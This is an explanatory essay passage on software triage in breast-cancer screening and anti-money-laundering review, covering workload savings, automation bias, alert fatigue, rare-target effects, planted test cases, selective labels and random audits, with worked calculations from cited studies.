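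Murphy attributes the recalls to the software, but they more likely came from the second radiologists, because the software would be unlikely to recall a woman it had rated low risk. If so, radiologists read about 42,600 low-risk scans a second time to find one cancer, which would take almost 300 hours at 25 seconds per scan. They found the other 11 cancers among about 13,000 scans. Dropping the second reading of low-risk scans seems worthwhile, especially since one radiologist would still read every scan. But the test used old scans, and first readers might become more or less careful if they knew that nobody would check most of their work.

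### Scans that no person reads

Clearing low-risk scans without any radiologist saves the most work, but it also removes the last person who could notice a mistake. In the Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations, this would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The study used tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a three-dimensional image. According to Chae, the software would give a randomly chosen scan with cancer, including interval cancers, a higher score than one without cancer about 93% of the time.

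PRAIM suggests a similar loss. In its comparison group, where radiologists read without the software, 25 of the 1,202 cancers (2.1%) were in scans the software had tagged normal. If screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a 2.7% loss means about one missed cancer per 6,000 women screened.

Letting software clear normal scans without a radiologist would also spare many women a false alarm. In PRAIM's software group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans were tagged normal and found cancer in only 20 of them. The researchers estimated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, recalls would have been 15% lower than with ordinary double reading, and detection still 16.7% higher. The extra cancers found through alerts would have far outnumbered those missed. This estimate comes from existing readings, though, and radiologists might judge the remaining scans differently if they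 no longer read the normal ones.

A Spanish study of 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024 came closer to real use. It counted scans that the software rated low risk as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. For each additional cancer found, about six more women without cancer had further tests, which is a real drawback, though many programmes might accept it.

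The study probably applied both methods to the same women's scans, because a difference of one cancer per 1,000 between two separate groups of about 15,650 could easily be chance. If so, radiologists still read the scans that the software cleared, so no woman depended on the software alone. Detection and recalls rose only with ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, they stayed about the same while workload fell by 65.5%.

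Software can't clear every scan, because some are outside its intended use. In GEMINI, the software could not assess about one examination in ten. In the British study of Google's software, 8.7% of cases, including those of women with breast implants, still needed two human readers.

### What fills the working day

When software sorts the scans, high-scoring scans make up a larger share of a radiologist's readings. Under ordinary double reading, the highest-scoring tenth of scans make up 10% of readings. Under MASAI's rule, two radiologists read each of those scans and one reads each of the others, so the top tenth make up 20 of every 110 readings, or 18%. If software cleared 64% of scans and two radiologists read each of the rest, the top tenth would make up 28%.

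In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan that the software tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other scan. The software tagged 59% of scans as normal. If radiologists no longer had to read those, they would have 59% fewer scans to read, but their reading time would fall by only 46%. They would have to work much faster to read as many scans per hour as before.

Losing the easy scans may also have drawbacks for radiologists. *Radiologist burnout* points out that a steady run of normal mammograms helps them remember what normal anatomy looks like, and that they use such scans to teach trainees. Fewer repetitive readings might reduce fatigue, but a day of mostly suspicious scans could be more tiring.

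Dismissing false flags is a new task, but usually a quick one. In GEMINI, 63% of the extra reviews took less than 30 seconds and 27% took between 30 seconds and a minute. If each review took the midpoint of its time range, the total would be about 12 hours, or a little over an hour for each cancer found. Staff time would be two or three times that, because two or three people took part in each review.

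The senior readers dismissed more than half of the false flags because the area had not changed since the woman's last mammogram. Software might avoid many such flags by comparing the two scans, but this may be hard to achieve. In the Norwegian study of tomosynthesis, adding earlier scans did not significantly improve accuracy.

Radiologists also examine the women they recall, which takes far longer than reading a scan. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that a rise in recalls from 3.2% to 5.5% would increase this work from 6.2 to 10.8 years of one radiologist's time. This increase would be greater than the time saved by replacing one of two readers. In MASAI's interim results, recalls were 2.2% with software and 2.0% without (*Augmentation or erosion?*), so most of the time saved there should remain.

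Britain has about 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and Xi and Golden cite a projection that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2028. Software could ease some of the shortage in screening, but the rest of radiology is short of staff too. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes EDITH, a British trial of software for reading mammograms, but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

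Screening programmes may hand more of the reading to software to save money than they would to cover the staff shortage. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled 100,000 British women invited to screening at age 50 and found that replacing both human readers with software was very likely the most cost-effective choice. Adding software to two human readers did the most for women's health, but cost too much for the extra benefit. Replacing both readers would save the health service an estimated £26 million a year, about 13% of what the screening programme spends. The researchers warn that the software's modest advantage in accuracy could shrink in routine use.

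## How a flag, or its absence, changes the reviewer's judgement

Software can save work or catch extra cases only if people still judge well when they can see its output. Reviewers may follow a wrong flag or look less carefully when a case has no flag, both of which are forms of automation bias. After many false flags, they may dismiss a correct one. They also tend to miss rare things because they are rare, with or without software. These four effects need separate treatment because a remedy for one can make another worse.

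### Ability and willingness

Signal detection theory separates two parts of a yes-or-no judgement: how well a person can tell real cases from harmless ones, and how readily the person says yes. Suppose each woman's scan gives a radiologist an impression of how suspicious it is. Cancers give stronger impressions on average, but some harmless scans look worse than some cancers. The gap between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ and measures the radiologist's ability to tell them apart. The radiologist recalls the woman if the impression is above a cut-off, and a lower cut-off means saying yes more readily.

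If d′ is 2 and the cut-off is one standard deviation above the average harmless scan, the radiologist recalls 84% of women with cancer and 16% of those without. Raising the cut-off by half a standard deviation changes these figures to 69% and 7%. The radiologist sees just as well as before but misses almost twice as many cancers. Researchers can work backwards from the two percentages:

d′ = z(share of real cases called suspicious) − z(share of harmless cases called suspicious)

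Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 84% becomes 1, 16% becomes −1, and d′ is 2.

| Effect | Change in willingness to say yes | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Following a wrong flag | Rises for flagged cases | A false alarm |
| Relaxing without a flag | Falls for unflagged cases | A miss that the software also made |
| Dismissing flags after many false ones | Falls for flagged cases | A miss that the software had caught |
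| Missing rare targets | Falls for all cases | A miss |

The presence or absence of a flag can also change how well a reader detects tumours. A reader who searches less of the image may never notice a tumour, while a mark in the right place can reveal one the reader had overlooked.

### Following a wrong flag

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

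| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| 5 very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These drops are very large, but every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well the radiologists would have graded the same scans without one. A wrong grade also may not change what happens to the woman. The result is therefore good evidence that suggestions can mislead radiologists, but weaker evidence of how many women this would harm.

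Experience seems to protect reviewers from false flags in particular. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern with nine readers and 20 brain scans. When the software falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without the mark. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so experience may protect reviewers less than these results suggest.

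### Relaxing when there is no flag

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026) suggests that experience protects people less well when the software misses something. In the experiment, ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms alone, then judged the same ones six weeks later with commercial software, while cameras tracked their eyes. The software marked any area that it scored 10 or more out of 100.

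The researchers chose many cases that the software got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 harmless scans. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, so the typical reader found five or six of the 14 instead of 10. On the harmless scans with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

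The second result is surprising, because specificity should have fallen if the readers had followed the false marks. Instead, they said yes less often, to 39% rather than 71% of the missed cancers and 61% rather than 79% of the falsely marked scans. This looks more like a drop in willingness to say yes than in ability. The scores beside the marks may help explain it, because a low-scoring mark can evidently reassure a reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a harmless scan on which six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when they worked alone. Only two did with the software, which had scored its three marks at 35, 35 and 10.

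Readers' eye movements changed much less than detection, which fell by almost half. On the missed cancers, readers paused on 0.44 points per second with the software and 0.47 without it, a difference of about 6%. On the false marks, each pause lasted 0.54 seconds with the software and 0.56 without it, a difference of about 4%. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) attributes the missed cancers to reduced search effort. But with differences this small, the readers may well have looked at many of the tumours and decided they were harmless.

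Ten readers is a small sample, but probably all ten did worse with the software, since the p-value for the drop in sensitivity was 0.002, about the lowest this kind of test can give with ten people. The fixed order is a bigger problem. Everyone read without the software first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the software from that of a second sitting, when readers might have been more bored or more reluctant to recall women. Remembering the cases should, if anything, have helped them. A control group that read twice without the software would have separated the two effects.

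The 39% is a poor estimate for ordinary screening because of how the cases were selected. In ordinary screening, software is wrong about far fewer visible cancers. The readers also had little experience of working with AI. With more experience, they might learn when to ignore it, or come to trust it more after months of good performance. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers might not notice if a software update made the program worse.

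### When the help still pays

Software that makes readers relax can still find more cancers overall, if it flags enough of them. Suppose a reader working alone finds 80% of cancers. With software, the same reader finds 90% of the cancers it flags but only 39% of those it doesn't. If s is the share of cancers flagged, the reader finds:

0.90s + 0.39(1 − s)

This is better than 80% only when s is above 0.41 ÷ 0.51, or about 80%.

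| Share of cancers the software flags | Share the reader finds with its help | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 72% | −8 points |
| 80% | 80% | None |
| 90% | 85% | +5 points |
| 95% | 87% | +7 points |

The first row has the same share of flagged cancers as the Nottingham experiment, where the software had flagged 26 of the 40. At these rates, software that flags just under two-thirds of cancers would do clear harm.

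The example seems to conflict with MASAI, where sensitivity was higher with software than without. In the Norwegian figures from earlier sections, the software puts only about 77% of all cancers, including interval cancers, in its top tenth. That is below the break-even point, so by the example's reasoning the software should have made screening worse.

This is probably because the example assumes that an unaided reader has the same 80% chance of finding every cancer, but software and people tend to miss the same cancers. The Norwegian figures imply that radiologists working without software found about 86% of the cancers in the top tenth and only 43% of the others. Since they already missed most of the cancers outside the top tenth, relaxing on those scans could add far fewer misses than in the example.

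If the software cut that 43% in the same proportion as in the experiment, to 24%, the radiologists would miss about 4.5 more of every 100 cancers. To make up for this, they would need to find 92% of the flagged cancers instead of 86%, which is a plausible gain. The calculation is rough because it combines two Norwegian studies and treats a score in the top tenth as a flag. MASAI also gave the highest-scoring scans a second reader. Still, the calculation shows that readers can pay much less attention to unflagged scans while screening as a whole improves.

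Experiments that do not concentrate on the software's mistakes also give better results. *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (RSNA, 2025) describes one in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 75 women with cancer and 75 without. With software, they separated the two groups better across all possible cut-offs, although their average sensitivity and specificity did not clearly change. They also spent longer looking at the tumours. In a prospective study published in *Radiology*, software raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists close to that of breast specialists (Hall, *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, 2026).

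In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane attributes these opposite July results to the person reading alongside the software. The choice of cases is a simpler explanation. The Nottingham researchers built a test in which the software was wrong on almost half the cases, while the other study measured detection in ordinary work.

### How much weight to give the software

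A reader is right to relax somewhat when the software does not flag a scan. With the illustrative software from the first section, which has 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity, a woman's chance of having cancer rises from 0.6% to 6.4% if the software flags her scan and falls below 0.07% if it does not. The reader should therefore want stronger evidence before recalling a woman whose scan was not flagged, but it is hard to know how much stronger.

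Suppose a reader notices a faint shadow that is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without. On that evidence alone, the chance of cancer is about 11%. If the software's result is independent evidence, a flag raises the chance to 58% and no flag lowers it to 1.3%. But if the software catches only 45% of tumours that look like this one, roughly the share of interval cancers it caught in Norway, the lack of a flag lowers the chance only to 6.7%. A reader who relied on the software's overall sensitivity would estimate 1.3%, about a fifth of the correct figure.

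Telling reviewers the software's overall error rate may not help them much, and could make them too confident in the cases where the software is weak. They need to know which kinds of tumour or fraud it tends to miss.

Several experiments have measured how far people move towards a machine's answer. In one, described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. Their final estimates resembled a weighted average of their own judgement and the AI's, with a moderate weight on the AI's that grew under time pressure. The experts did better overall with AI, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

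In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would help overall if it were right more than about 26% of the time. For the students in the study, who gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, the threshold would be 42%. Both are far below the 80% in the breast-cancer example. The threshold depends on how much accuracy people lose when the AI is wrong, so a hospital can't assume that the threshold for one task applies to another.

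### Flags that reviewers stop believing

Safety systems often have low alarm thresholds so that they miss very little, so most of their alarms are false. Operators may then respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect (*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*). In screening, this effect would lead radiologists to dismiss the software's correct flags.

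In ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish study mentioned earlier, two radiologists and the software each judged scans from 54,991 women, and a panel then decided whom to recall. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues compared the panel's decisions according to which of the three had flagged the scan, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*.

| Who flagged the scan | Scans | Share the panel recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
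|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Software and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25% |
| Two radiologists, not the software | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34% |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman when only one radiologist had flagged her scan as when only the software had. Yet women recalled on the software's flag alone were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those recalled on one radiologist's flag alone. Dembrower and colleagues conclude that the panel relied more on a fellow radiologist than on the software, which could waste part of the software's benefit.

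That conclusion is plausible, but the high cancer rate does not prove it. A panel that recalls only the women with the clearest software flags will find cancer in many of them, even if nearly all its dismissals are right. The researchers also acknowledge in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* that the software may have flagged signs that are harder for people to see. The number of interval cancers among the 1,800 women whose software-only flags the panel dismissed would show whether it dismissed too many.

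The table is stronger evidence about scans the software didn't flag. When both radiologists flagged a scan and the software didn't, the panel recalled 360 women, of whom only nine had cancer. Giving more weight to the missing flag would have spared many women a false alarm, at the risk of missing some of those nine cancers. The Swedish panel may therefore have relied too little on the absence of a flag, unlike the Nottingham readers, who seem to have relied on it too much.

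Radiologists in different programmes seem to believe flags more when more of them are right. In the German study PRAIM, about one late alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, and radiologists recalled 24% of the women whose scans triggered one. In Britain's GEMINI study, one flag in 122 led to a diagnosis, and radiologists recalled 4% of the women flagged. The comparison is partly circular, because doctors find cancers only in women they recall. Research on other warnings is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that drivers ignored both high- and low-reliability warnings, and it cites simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same at different false-alarm rates.

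One remedy is to hide weak marks, which should make the remaining ones more believable and might also save time. In the Nottingham experiment, readers spent a median of 34 seconds on scans with four or more marks and 25 seconds on scans with none, though scans with many marks may simply be harder to read.

A stricter threshold also leaves some weakly marked cancers with no mark. In the break-even example, if it reduced the share of cancers flagged from 90% to 88%, the reader would have to find 91.2% of the flagged cancers, instead of 90%, to catch as many cancers overall. That may be achievable if there were enough distracting marks before. Taib and colleagues recommend reducing missed cancers without adding marks, according to AuntMinnie, but that requires better software, because changing the threshold of an existing program can't do both.

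### Explanations for fraud analysts

Banks often show analysts a model's score together with the reasons for it. LIME, a common method for finding these reasons, slightly changes the details of a payment to see which ones most affect the score. The reasons are meant to help analysts catch the model's mistakes.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested this with fraud analysts, who judged payments using the payment data alone, the data and the model's score, or the data, the score and an explanation. When they had the score but no explanation, the analysts worked faster than with the data alone, but their accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower. They caught fewer frauds and wrongly suspected more legitimate payments, which suggests they were worse at telling the two apart, whether or not their willingness to suspect fraud also changed. Only the fall in accuracy was statistically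 clear.

In 300 decisions, analysts who also saw LIME explanations caught 27% of the frauds and wrongly suspected 10% of the legitimate payments. Their overall accuracy of 59% implies that about half of the payments were fraudulent, yet they judged fewer than one in five payments to be fraudulent. They may have expected fraud to be as rare in the test as it is in their everyday work. If so, the test understates how well they would do at work, and perhaps how useful the score and explanations would be there.

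A follow-up, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), aimed for more realistic conditions and asked analysts how they used the explanations. One stopped using them when they did not make sense, and worked much faster without them. Another read and double-checked them, but expected to speed up after coming to trust them. These habits suggest that explanations get the most scrutiny while they are new, so an experiment lasting a few days could miss the automation bias that develops later.

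### Heatmaps, first impressions and error rates

Results on explanations are more encouraging in radiology. Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, led an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: alone, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps of the areas that had most influenced the AI. The researchers changed 30% of the AI's grades by one category without telling the radiologists (AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*).

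| When the radiologist saw the altered grade | Followed it, without heatmaps | Followed it, with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Before judging | 65 of 180 (36%) | 32 of 180 (18%) |
| After a first judgement | 61 of 180 (34%) | 31 of 180 (17%) |

Heatmaps halved the rate at which the radiologists followed wrong advice, but there are two reasons to doubt they would do so in a clinic. First, the heatmap session seems to have always come last, after the radiologists had read the same cases twice. Second, the researchers altered the grade but presumably kept the original model's heatmap, so the radiologists could have noticed a mismatch and suspected an error. When real software makes a mistake, the grade and the heatmap come from the same faulty analysis. Pesapane warns elsewhere that such a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

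The table also casts doubt on the popular remedy of having reviewers judge a case before they see the software's answer. In the experiment, radiologists who did this still changed their initial view, and the rate at which they followed wrong advice fell by only about two percentage points. Pesapane calls the practice the cheapest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the software's result may work better if that result can then raise their suspicion but not lower it. PRAIM's alerts came after the radiologist had decided, so the absence of an alert could not prevent a recall. But PRAIM's radiologists saw in advance the "normal" tags, which could have prevented recalls. Reviewers who know that an alert will follow a mistake might also take less care over their first judgement.

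Another proposal is to show how reliable the software is on each scan. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists confidence levels among the possible safeguards, along with making users feel accountable for their decisions. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes one such system, presented in late 2026, with a sensitivity of 93%. Its negative predictive value, the share of all-clears that are right, was 94.6%. In ordinary screening, calling every woman healthy would be right more than 99% of the time, so the test must have included an unusually large share of cancers. Neither figure measures whether readers became less likely to follow the software when it was wrong.

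### Missing things because they are rare

People become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare instead of present about half the time, willingness to report one fell by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while the ability to tell whether a target was present did not clearly change. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data.

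The best evidence from real screening comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the ordinary work of 14 American radiologists, none of whom reported noticing. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half of the women had cancer.

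| | Ordinary work (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal scans called suspicious | 20% | 27% |

Lower willingness explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it. If the radiologists' ability had stayed the same, their false alarm rate should have fallen to about 10% when they missed 30% of the cancers, but it was about 20%. Their ability, measured as d′, was about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 at work. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, but distraction and tiredness during a normal working day may also have contributed.

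Software that sorts cases changes how common targets are in each queue. Radiologists will see more cancers among high-scoring scans and hardly any among low-scoring ones, so they may become less willing to report cancer in the low-scoring queue, where the cancers missed by the software end up. This adds to any drop in vigilance caused by the missing flag. In the Nottingham experiment, two-thirds of the scans showed cancer, so the rarity of targets can't explain its results.

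The rare-target effect also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that it was stronger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. In some image-sorting experiments without feedback, including the galaxy-sorting experiment described earlier, people instead became readier to call things the rare type. Bank analysts seldom learn the truth about an alert, so laboratory results with constant feedback may overstate the effect on them.

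### Planting known cases

Because real threats are rare, airports use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener at once that the item was a test. Screeners see threats more often, and managers can measure how many they catch. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students, who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. At first, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained one, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the Ts in the original 250 without a significant rise in false alarms.

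Later experiments in the same series found that when there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted cases showed it. Eye tracking suggested that planted cases directed attention towards familiar features rather than making people inspect more of the display. A bank that planted only structured cash deposits might therefore help its analysts detect structuring but not other kinds of laundering. The benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common, not from the feedback.

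Evidence from breast screening is less favourable. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found in 2016 that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Test cases may still help where only one person screens each case, as with most scans under MASAI's rule.

In a programme with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, raising the apparent rate to 5% would take about 460 planted cancers for every 10,000 real scans. At 25 seconds each, reading them would add about three hours to the roughly 70 that one reader already spends. Preparing them is harder. Evans and colleagues had to invent patient records for their 100 cases, link the records to the right images and keep the results out of official reports.

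Planting could also produce more false alarms if it mainly makes reviewers more willing to call a scan suspicious. For every 10,000 women screened, a programme that moved all the way from the first column of the table above to the second would find about 11 more cancers and wrongly call about 700 more women's scans suspicious. The real increase in false alarms would probably be smaller, since 20% is a very high false-alarm rate for screening, but a programme would need to measure recalls as well as cancers found.

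Planting a few cases to measure performance is much easier than planting enough to change it. Evans and colleagues suggest routinely planting cases as an audit method, and their 100 cases did not noticeably disturb the clinic. A bank could plant files based on past convictions to estimate directly how often analysts close alerts on real launderers. The files would need believable payment histories, company records and replies from the customer's relationship manager, because analysts would have to investigate them like any other alert.

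## How missed cases among the unflagged are found

A bank or hospital usually has plenty of evidence in its records about the cases its software flags, but very little about the rest. To find missed cases, it must either wait for them to come to light or search the unflagged cases. Because the same records often train the next version of the software, an undetected miss can lead to more misses of the same kind.

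### Labels that depend on who looked

People learn the truth mostly about cases that somebody chose to examine, which researchers call the selective labels problem. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) use the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists medical testing, lending and financial auditing among the other fields with this problem.

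*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the problem formally. Let X be the data the software has on a case, let Y equal 1 if the case is real, and let D equal 1 if a person picked it out. The bank wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a case with data X is real. A model trained only on the cases people picked out estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance that a case with data X is real given that a person picked it out.

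A company can fill the gap by counting every unopened case as innocent, but then the model learns something else:

chance of a report = chance that someone opens the case × chance that the reviewer then reports it

A type of laundering that nobody ever opens gets a score near zero, however common it is.

*Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) used labels of this kind from Fremtind, a Norwegian insurer. Fremtind settles 99.9% of claims without investigation and treats them as legitimate. Of roughly 2.5 million claims, the laundering examples were the 148 that Fremtind had refused and reported to the authorities. The best model placed about 65% of the laundering claims in the top 2% to 6% of its ranking, compared with about 4% for a random order.

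A model that does well when tested against past investigations would be a great help to investigators, but the test measures how well it finds cases like the ones they had already caught. If the model gave a high score to a launderer whom nobody had investigated, the test would count that as a false alarm. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

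### One error, followed round the loop

Suppose the customer with the three cash deposits just under $10,000 is laundering money, but the analyst closes the alert. Two of the bank's 20 earlier alerts on similar customers led to reports, so a very simple model gives such customers a score of 10%. The bank flags every score of 10% or more.

The bank records the closed alert as another harmless case, so the score for similar customers falls to 2 ÷ 21, or 9.5%. If the analyst had reported the customer, the score would have risen to 3 ÷ 21, or 14.3%. The next similar customer is just below the threshold, so no analyst opens the account. If the bank counts unopened accounts as honest, the score falls again, to 9.1%. After 20 such unopened accounts, it is 4.9%.

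A real model is trained on far more cases, so a single error would barely change it, but it could change a lot if many analysts made the same error. The bank can leave unopened accounts out of the training data, which keeps these customers' scores from falling further but doesn't bring them back above the threshold.

Labels from outside the bank can help find cases it missed. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. The system learns from analysts' decisions and from police orders to seize funds, which may concern customers the bank had never suspected. Most of the labelled customers were mules, so the developers added unlabelled customers as negative examples until there were five negatives for every mule.

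By the numbers given, that adds about 7,900 people whom nobody had checked. If mules were as rare as launderers at the hypothetical bank, only about four of them would be mules, too few to do much harm. The larger weakness is that a type of mule unknown to both police and analysts can appear only among the negatives.

### How the truth arrives

| | How a miss comes to light | Usual delay | What stays hidden |
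|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | A doctor diagnoses cancer between screenings | Months to about two years | Cancers that cause no symptoms yet |
| Card fraud | The customer disputes a payment | Weeks | Frauds nobody notices, and good payments the bank blocked |
| Money laundering | Police ask about the customer, or branch staff raise concerns | Months or years, if ever | Unknown |

Screening programmes are best placed to find missed cases, because a growing tumour eventually causes symptoms whether or not anyone flagged the scan. Cancer registries record diagnoses across a region or country, so a programme can match them with its own list of normal results and count the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening is due. Some of those tumours were not visible at screening, so radiologists have to re-examine the old images to decide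 which were missed.

A bank sees the outcome of a card payment only if it lets the payment through, just as a court sees how a defendant behaves on bail only if it releases the defendant. A customer may dispute a fraudulent payment, but if the bank blocks a legitimate one, it may not learn of the mistake unless the customer complains.

Laundering seldom has a victim who would complain to the bank, and the authorities give little feedback. American financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are, so FinCEN, which collects them, can't tell the banks. GAO also explains that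 a 2021 law requires the Department of Justice to publish yearly statistics on how the reports are used and FinCEN to give more feedback. The tax authority's criminal investigators have also started an initiative to tell banks how they use the data (Mondaq's *IRS-CI Announces a New Initiative to Enhance BSA Information Sharing*).

Better feedback would help banks write fewer useless reports, but it would not reveal launderers they never reported. The feedback may also be slow or inconclusive. Goldar and colleagues searched public court records and found that none of Fremtind's 148 reported claims had led to a prosecution for money laundering.

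### Looking just below the threshold

A bank that can't wait for later events to reveal missed cases can review some that scored just below the threshold for a flag. If many of them turn out to be suspicious, the threshold is too high. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank did this from 2007 to 2012. The bank had capped the number of alerts from the six rules that produced the most, which allowed it to employ fewer investigators, and it tested samples from just below the caps.

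In November 2011, the bank's staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. Most ordinary alerts lead to no report, so this was strong evidence that the caps were causing the bank to miss suspicious activity. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012. When it later reviewed a limited period, mostly in 2013 and 2014, it filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of activity it had missed because alerts were suppressed.

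Sampling just below a threshold can find only missed cases that scored close to it. U.S. Bank blocked new alerts from the same rules on any account that had triggered one in the past 90 days, even if the first alert had led to a report. A review of just three rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. These alerts could have been far above the threshold, so a sample from just below it might have missed them. Such a sample could also miss a launderer whose method none of the rules measured, because that customer might have a very low score.

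### Random audits and second reviews

A random audit can find any kind of miss because the cases people examine are chosen by chance. For the same reason, its results make good training data and can correct a score that has drifted down through the loop described above. But finding any misses takes a very large sample when they are rare.

If a share p of unflagged accounts are misses, the chance that n random audits find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

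(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The last column below applies the limit to the hypothetical bank's 989,605 unflagged accounts, 100 of which belong to launderers.

| Random audits, no misses found | Miss rate could still be as high as | Launderers who could still be there |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 990 |
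| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99 |

Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 audits that find no missed cases. At half an hour each, the audits would occupy eight or nine analysts for a year.

Even this assumes that the auditors never make mistakes. If they recognise only 70% of launderers, the bank needs about 43,000 clean audits. False alarms are a worse problem. If the auditors wrongly suspect just 1% of honest customers, 30,000 audits will produce about 300 false suspicions and two real ones, and the bank will have no good way to tell them apart. Random audits work much better when an investigator can find out the truth, for example by asking a cardholder whether they made a payment.

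A bank can find more missed launderers with the same number of audits by auditing more heavily just below the threshold. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed launderers are among the 50,000 accounts closest to it. Auditing one in 10 of those accounts and one in 1,000 of the others takes about 5,900 audits, which will include about eight launderers. The same number of audits spread evenly would include fewer than one. To estimate the total, the bank counts each launderer found near the threshold as 10 and each one found elsewhere as 1,000. The estimate is weakest for the low-scoring accounts, where about 940 audits could all come back clean even if there were some 3,000 launderers in the group.

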